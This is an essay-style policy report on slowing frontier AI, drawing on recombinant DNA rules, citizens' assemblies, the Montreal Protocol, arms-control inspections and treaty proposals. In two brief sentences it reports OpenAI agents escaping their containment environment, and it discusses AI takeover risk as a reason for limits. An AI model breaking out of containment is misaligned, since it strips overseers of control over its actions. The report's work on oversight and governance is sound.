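Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. The committee discussed the proposal and the public's comments in an open meeting, and the NIH's director made the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Most of the changes loosened the rules.

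| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used |
| 1981 | Exempted most experiments with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Lowered containment further and replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review |

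Some of this followed from evidence. In 1977 a meeting of specialists on infectious disease concluded that K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, couldn't become an epidemic strain. Researchers then tested something close to the worst case by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into K-12 in a P4 laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA didn't infect the mice.

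The rules for recombinant DNA research started tight and loosened as people learned more, which is roughly how an adaptive speed limit should work. But biologists could run a dangerous experiment in a sealed room and be fairly sure that it would stay there. AI researchers lack that advantage. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment that was supposed to contain them. Most of the pressure on the committee also came from scientists who wanted looser rules, because they knew exactly which experiments they were missing. In 1981 two prominent biologists proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee refused, and the guidelines stayed compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

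### Why biologists could hold back

In 1974 few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another. They also depended on public grants. In 1980 an American investigator got around American rules by carrying out the first gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel. The NIH later barred the investigator from funding, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Appendix B* (2014).

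Frontier AI also has few laboratories, but private investors and customers fund them. Control over chips is the closest equivalent to the NIH's leverage.

Commercial stakes were low at first. Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, started in 1976 and didn't have a drug on the market until 1982. Even so, commercial pressure on the rules began early. In early 1977 a University of California team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team said it destroyed the results and started again.

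The guidelines did not cover private companies, except through a voluntary scheme from 1980. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy had asked President Ford to make sure that everyone followed the rules. Congress then considered several bills, including one from Kennedy for a national commission, but passed none. Many biologists lobbied against the bills.

Asilomar's organisers also kept subjects such as biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, because they wanted a meeting about laboratory safety that could reach agreement in four days. Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the decision went far beyond their technical expertise. *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020) describes the committee as the centrepiece of American scientific "self-regulation".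 Its members came mainly from universities, and the government added 14 people, six of them not biologists, only in December 1978. The NIH also funded the research it regulated, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had promoted the reactors it licensed.

The scientists' defenders can point out that nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA and that the early rules turned out stricter than necessary. This is some evidence that experts can restrain themselves when they are frightened and have little money at stake. But it doesn't answer Kennedy's complaint, because people who weren't consulted would have shared the harm if the experts had been wrong.

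As laboratory work became routine, the committee turned to gene therapy. CancerNetwork reported that it approved the first human trial in 1990 and that the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, later planned to disband it. The committee remained as an adviser, but the FDA took over the decision on each trial. In April 2019 the NIH ended the committee's role in reviewing gene therapy trials, renamed it, and widened its subject to emerging biotechnologies (NIH (2019)). The renamed committee first met that December.

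The gene therapy researcher James Wilson thought the committee had done its job and could be disbanded (Medical Xpress, 2018). Wilson wasn't neutral, since he had headed the institute that ran a trial in which a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999. Hammond regretted the loss of the highest level of review for experiments with new risks. The limits on recombinant DNA research mostly disappeared within six years, whereas opponents of a limit on AI often fear that it would become permanent.

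### A city decides for itself

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. High school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

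The Cambridge City Council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected this because it would have set the two camps against each other. The manager instead appointed residents who had no stake in the dispute, none of whom had done biological research. The letter lists nine members, including a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, while Cambridge Day counts seven, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse.

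The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. In December it unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH's guidelines with some extra rules. Laboratories would have to write a safety manual and train their staff, and a new city committee would oversee them. The scientists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with each other about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed by the board's work.

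Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council made the recommendations law in February 1977. The vote was unanimous, and The Harvard Crimson noted that even Vellucci voted in favour.

The delay probably did little harm to science. The moratorium applied only to the riskier experiments, and Harvard kept building its laboratory in the meantime (The Harvard Crimson). The city's resulting rule covered research regardless of who funded it. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and the next year it began requiring companies to get permits. Biogen moved in soon afterwards, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT were the main attraction, but local regulation didn't drive the industry away.

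### Landemore's global assembly

The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people to make decisions on a much larger scale. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually with quotas so that it matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote. In a Fortune article, Landemore (2023) argued for choosing citizens at random to govern AI.

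Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The stag hunt has the same structure as the racing game in which both companies would rather slow down together than win alone, so assurance that the other company will slow down matters more than penalties. Landemore and Tang think the comparison applies to the United States and China as well as to companies.

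Assurance gets harder to provide as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a company will slow down only if it is more than 50% sure that all its rivals will too. With one rival, it has to be more than 50% sure that the rival will slow down. With four rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 84% sure of each, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 50%.

Outside evaluators could supply some of this assurance. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that all sides find credible. An assembly independent of all sides might fill this role.

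The assembly would still depend on evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the laboratories. A witness also doesn't help if one of the players would rather win than slow down together. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The game described in the essay doesn't fit a president who believes this.

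The assembly would mainly consider how fast AI capabilities should advance, but it wouldn't have to choose a single speed. Tang said in an interview (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026) that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power that would have gone into systems nobody understands should go to areas known to be safe.

#### How it would work and bind

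Landemore gave a more detailed plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026). It would produce a "global constitution" for AI in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators.
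3. Local and national assemblies meet, where possible alongside referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then approves, changes or replaces the text.

The first stage is technically plausible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But the companies whose speed is in dispute would run the consultation, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this problem, and that chatbot users don't represent humanity. The models aren't neutral either. The Economist found that their answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average respondent to a survey of 88 countries. The later stages are supposed to correct these faults.

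The constitution would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but breaking it would damage a country's reputation. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. These pressures might work for broad principles, but they are a poor way to enforce a 60-day waiting period. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties that turned it into binding law took effect in 1976.

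### What happened in Ireland and France

National assemblies offer better evidence. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021.

Ireland's citizens' assembly is the best-known success. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, and in May 2018 a similar share of voters, 66%, chose to remove the ban in a referendum.

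Referendums that follow citizens' assemblies do not always pass. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting against. Both changes came from a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had altered the wording. Random selection can also fail. In 2018 organisers removed seven members of the first assembly because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

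France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a harder task, closer to what an AI assembly would face. Its 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020, on a budget of about €5.4 million, to find fair ways of cutting emissions by 40% from their 1990 level. They produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation, but he immediately rejected three.

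Estimates of how many proposals became law vary. The news site Reporterre found in March 2021 that the government had adopted about 10% unchanged and weakened another 37%. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, says more than 60% have been implemented. Much of the difference comes from whether weakened proposals count as implemented. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

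One of the convention's proposals was to delay the adoption of 5G mobile networks through a moratorium until their effects on health and the climate had been assessed. Macron mocked the idea in September 2020 by comparing its supporters to the Amish. The convention had no power to enforce its proposal, and the government auctioned the frequencies weeks later.

### Expertise, speed and authority

Cambridge's board suggests that ordinary people can learn enough about a technology in four months to reach a sensible decision, despite critics' claim that they can't judge what they don't understand. However, the board had a narrow question, and the side with more scientists also had the more polished argument. An AI panel would be better at deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefits, than at estimating how much a compute cap would reduce that risk. Experts have no special authority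 on what risk is acceptable, since a biologist knows no more than a typewriter clerk about how much danger the clerk should accept. But they could work out a cap that meets the panel's standard.

Polls can't replace citizen panels. In the five polls Hendrix compared, between 55% and 77% of American adults said in 2026 that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But each poll worded the question differently, and none asked people to weigh a slower cure for a disease against a lower chance of catastrophe.

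Speed is a more serious problem. The French convention took nine months, and at the rate of early 2026, five to ten new models would take the lead in that time. A standing panel would help. One proposal in Tech Policy Press would have 100 people serve for two years after a three-month briefing, though their job would be to choose among constitutions for AI models. Cambridge had a simpler solution and stopped the disputed experiments until the board had reported. An AI law could likewise hold research computing power at its current level for six months while a panel deliberated. Companies that would otherwise gain from every delay would then want the panel to finish quickly.

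A global assembly's main weakness is its lack of authority. If 150 seats were allocated by population, India would have about 27, China 26 and the United States six. Congress seems unlikely to let such a body slow American companies, and Chinese members seem unlikely to speak freely against their government. Yet giving the United States more seats because it has the leading laboratories would undermine the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

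A related objection is that the public can't elect panel members or vote them out. Defenders reply that people chosen by lottery don't have to please donors or win elections. That makes them harder to lobby, but it doesn't give them the right to command anyone. *AI and Democratic Publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to temporary panels and too little to the lasting groups through which people influence politics. Unions and parties, for example, can keep pressing a government after a panel has disbanded.

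Landemore has also suggested, with the philosopher John Tasioulas, that a worldwide citizens' assembly could join or replace OpenAI's appointed board members (Democracy Without Borders). This would give citizens direct power over one company without waiting for a treaty, but the company might lose customers to rivals with ordinary boards.

Ireland and Cambridge suggest a more practical arrangement, in which an elected body or the voters turn the panel's advice into law. Congress could create a national panel and commit in advance to vote on its recommendations within 60 days. If Congress also kept a temporary cap until that vote, it couldn't ignore the panel as easily as Macron ignored the French one. A later Congress could repeal the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

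## An international body to limit the pace

A national commission, cap or citizens' panel can slow only the companies within its country's reach. Opponents of national limits argue that China would take the lead, or that development would move abroad. The world would get the same technology slightly later, perhaps from less careful developers.

Clark (2025) warned Congress that frontier training could shift overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had, unless the United States kept strong controls on computing power. Congress could reduce this risk by applying a limit to American companies wherever their computers are. It couldn't apply the limit to a Chinese company such as Moonshot, so the argument about China is harder to answer.

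### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the US lead over China range from about four months to a year. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project's figure is about a year. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four or five months behind in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored almost 17 points more than Kimi K3, which is equal to 14 months of progress on the trend since 2024. That comparison exaggerates the lead, because Fable 5.2 is a November model and Kimi K3 is a July one.

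The lead in chips is probably longer. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor the United States could control.

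A country that slows down alone can delay its progress only by the length of its lead before others catch up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is gone. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years. In both cases, the Americans end up six months behind where they would have been. This assumes that the Chinese companies don't depend on American progress. If they learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

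Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts this constraint and wants to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China to lengthen the lead. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that in December he said a joint temporary halt might be worth considering but doubted that it would last. He preferred a mix of national rules, chip controls and limits on copying models, which he hoped could add one or two years. That is longer than most estimates of the lead, so his plan works only if the chip controls slow China considerably or China also chooses to slow.

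The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, more time than any American lead can provide. The project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan's weakness is that the pause uses up the lead before anyone knows whether China will negotiate. A three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead.

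Others oppose any slowdown. Feith (2026) told the Senate in June that America must win the AI race, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a technological lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Their argument is strongest if a small lead in AI quickly becomes a military advantage. Bauschard doubts that it would, because drones also need factories, minerals and engineers. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan while it thinks it still can.

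Chinese officials have reacted badly to Amodei's plan. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. This is a fair description, and China has less reason to agree to slow down if it would stay cut off from chips even after agreeing.

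### How countries agreed on a rate for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an international limit that changes with the evidence. Countries signed it on 16 September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits each country's production and consumption of these gases, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore calculate consumption without tracking the gas in every refrigerator. They could calculate a country's supply of new AI chips in the same way.

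The first limit froze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989. Members then rewrote the later steps twice, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows the most a richer country could consume under each version, as a share of its 1986 consumption.

| From | 1987 version | 1990 version | 1992 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| January 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
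| January 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| January 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| January 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London meeting dropped an early cut but replaced a planned halving with a complete phase-out. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) also committed members to a review in 1992, aimed at speeding up the phase-out. At that review, members made the deadline four years earlier but still allowed small amounts for uses they agreed were essential.

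Members could move this quickly because a change to the schedule doesn't need ratification. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The change binds every member six months after the official notice, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) explains. The London adjustments took effect in about eight months. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals and needed ratification, took more than two years.

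The original voting rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the members' total consumption. If an AI treaty used the same rule but counted computing power instead of consumption, the United States could probably block any change alone, but China probably couldn't. Under the later rule, other countries could outvote both. Neither government is likely to accept a rule that lets other countries set the pace of its AI development.

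Panels of scientists, engineers and economists supply the evidence. Since 1990, members have had to review the limits at least every four years using the panels' reports, which cover the state of the ozone layer and which industries can switch to other chemicals. Four years is far too long for AI, and so is eight months. An AI body would need to meet every few months, or agree in advance on a range within which its staff could change the limit.

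The treaty also gave countries financial reasons to join. From 1990 members couldn't import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they couldn't export to them. Developing countries that used little CFC got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover their switching costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For AI, the equivalent reward could be access to chips in data centres that inspectors monitor. That would give China a reason to join, although every chip it received would make a later breach more dangerous.

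### Why CFCs were easier to limit

About two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made roughly a quarter. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with few developers and even fewer makers of the most advanced chips. But AI skills and methods spread much more easily than chemical plants. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need about an eightieth as much after four years, and many more organisations could afford the computing power to break the same limit.

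CFCs also had affordable substitutes that the same companies could sell, whereas a company that slows its AI research has no equally capable model to sell instead. The American government estimated in 1988 that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore wanted to act whatever others did. But many American officials believe that the country would be worse off if it slowed AI development alone.

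The third difference is that CFC violations can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year, measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Detecting the violation took years, but the delay only slowed the ozone layer's recovery somewhat. A secret AI project can't be detected by sampling the air, and it might give its owner a decisive advantage within a few years.

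### What could inspectors count?

Since nobody can detect an AI training run from the air, a treaty would need inspectors. Two older arrangements show what they can do.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations to bombs. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, leaving cameras and seals in place between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were inspecting its declared sites. A new agreement in 1997 gave them wider access in the countries that accept it. But the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers don't have to put their weapons programmes under inspection,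 whereas an AI treaty would have to start with the leading powers.

The United States and the Soviet Union, then the two leading powers, inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country around the clock. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Banning a whole class of missiles made inspection simpler, because finding even one proved a violation. Inspectors can't treat AI chips this way, because the same chip can translate a letter or train a dangerous model.

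An AI treaty would therefore have to cover both where chips are and what people do with them:

| What inspectors count | How | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records from the few manufacturers, reports by owners | Smuggled chips and those sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers, surprise visits | Small sites and hidden military ones |
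| Training runs | Access to the computers, later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | Better algorithms and research that needs little computing power |

A country can check the first two partly from outside. Checking training runs is much more intrusive than watching a factory gate, because it requires access to a rival's most valuable computers and could expose the secrets that make its models better.

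### A treaty that halts the frontier

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have written the most detailed treaty proposal. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades, so it's a pause rather than a way of pacing AI.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but people could keep using existing models.

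Nobody could keep more computing power together outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the 16 would take about two years to reach the level at which training is banned and about a week to reach the monitoring threshold. The rule would therefore stop small groups from breaking the ban quickly, but they could easily do some training that requires approval without getting it.

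The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise loosen the limit in effect every year. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions are also the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a new algorithm can start as a few pages of notes.

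An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could change its thresholds. The two countries would press others to join with offers of security and computing power, or with sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on a deal between the two powers alone, because they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years.

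The proposal has large drawbacks. It would end the American lead and give governments new powers to watch researchers and computers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also accept the risk that a country could leave the treaty and quickly restart AI development, because the proposal lets countries keep their chips. Without chips or the factories to make them, restarting might take a decade or more.

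Progress since 2025 has made the design harder to use. The design mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues warned that governments would also need to control the use of models once AI could do a substantial part of AI research. Developers may be close to that point. Inspectors might then have to check what millions of running copies of a model were working on, which is much harder than detecting a large training run.

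### One month to write the rules

In a note on the EA Forum, the research organisation Forethought proposes a much smaller step. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once AI reached a set threshold. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and met other conditions, such as not stealing American models.

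A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, using benchmarks, investment and economic data. Forethought wants the panel to act when an intelligence explosion is clearly near, but before AI poses a serious risk of taking over or one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. The convention would cover AI itself and other issues that fast progress might raise, including new weapons, claims to resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy once armies no longer need people.

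A one-month pause would do little to reduce a country's lead. Even a country only five months ahead would still be ahead afterwards, and the other countries would be pausing too. A fixed trigger also gives politicians a definite event to prepare for instead of a gradual change. Forethought expects that by then leaders will take the danger more seriously and AI will help them think it through.

The trigger is the weakest part of the proposal, because leading laboratories' accounts of the pace differed so much in autumn 2026 that a panel would have had trouble deciding whether it had been met. Governments might dismiss the next warning if the panel acted too early, and the models might already be dangerous if it acted too late. A reader of the note added that people could neglect the harms of gradual progress while waiting for explosive progress that never came.

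A month is also very little time for a treaty. Countries agreed on a general ozone treaty in 1985 and needed two more years to agree on the first limits. Forethought expects experts to do most of the drafting beforehand, and the convention could extend the pause. But the United States would make the final decisions, and delegates from China might reasonably wonder why their country should stop work when they could only give advice. The plan would be more attractive to China if the pause continued until both governments had accepted a text, although either could then use the talks to hold the other back.

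### What exists in 2026

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI but no body that can limit the technology. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel's findings go to a yearly discussion among governments that has no power to set limits, whereas the ozone treaty's panels report to members who can vote to change its limits.

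The United States and China have begun to talk directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Later that month, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

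None of this slows AI development. An incident channel might have carried a warning about OpenAI's escaped agents, but neither government has promised to report a sudden speedup in research. On the same trip, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for more coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days before the two leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries.

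The exchange on testing could matter more for pace than the incident channel, because two countries can't agree to limit the pace of AI until they measure it in the same way. They could also start with limits that need little trust. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI might similarly cover only the largest new data centres, which each country can watch from space, and leave smaller sites and algorithms for later.
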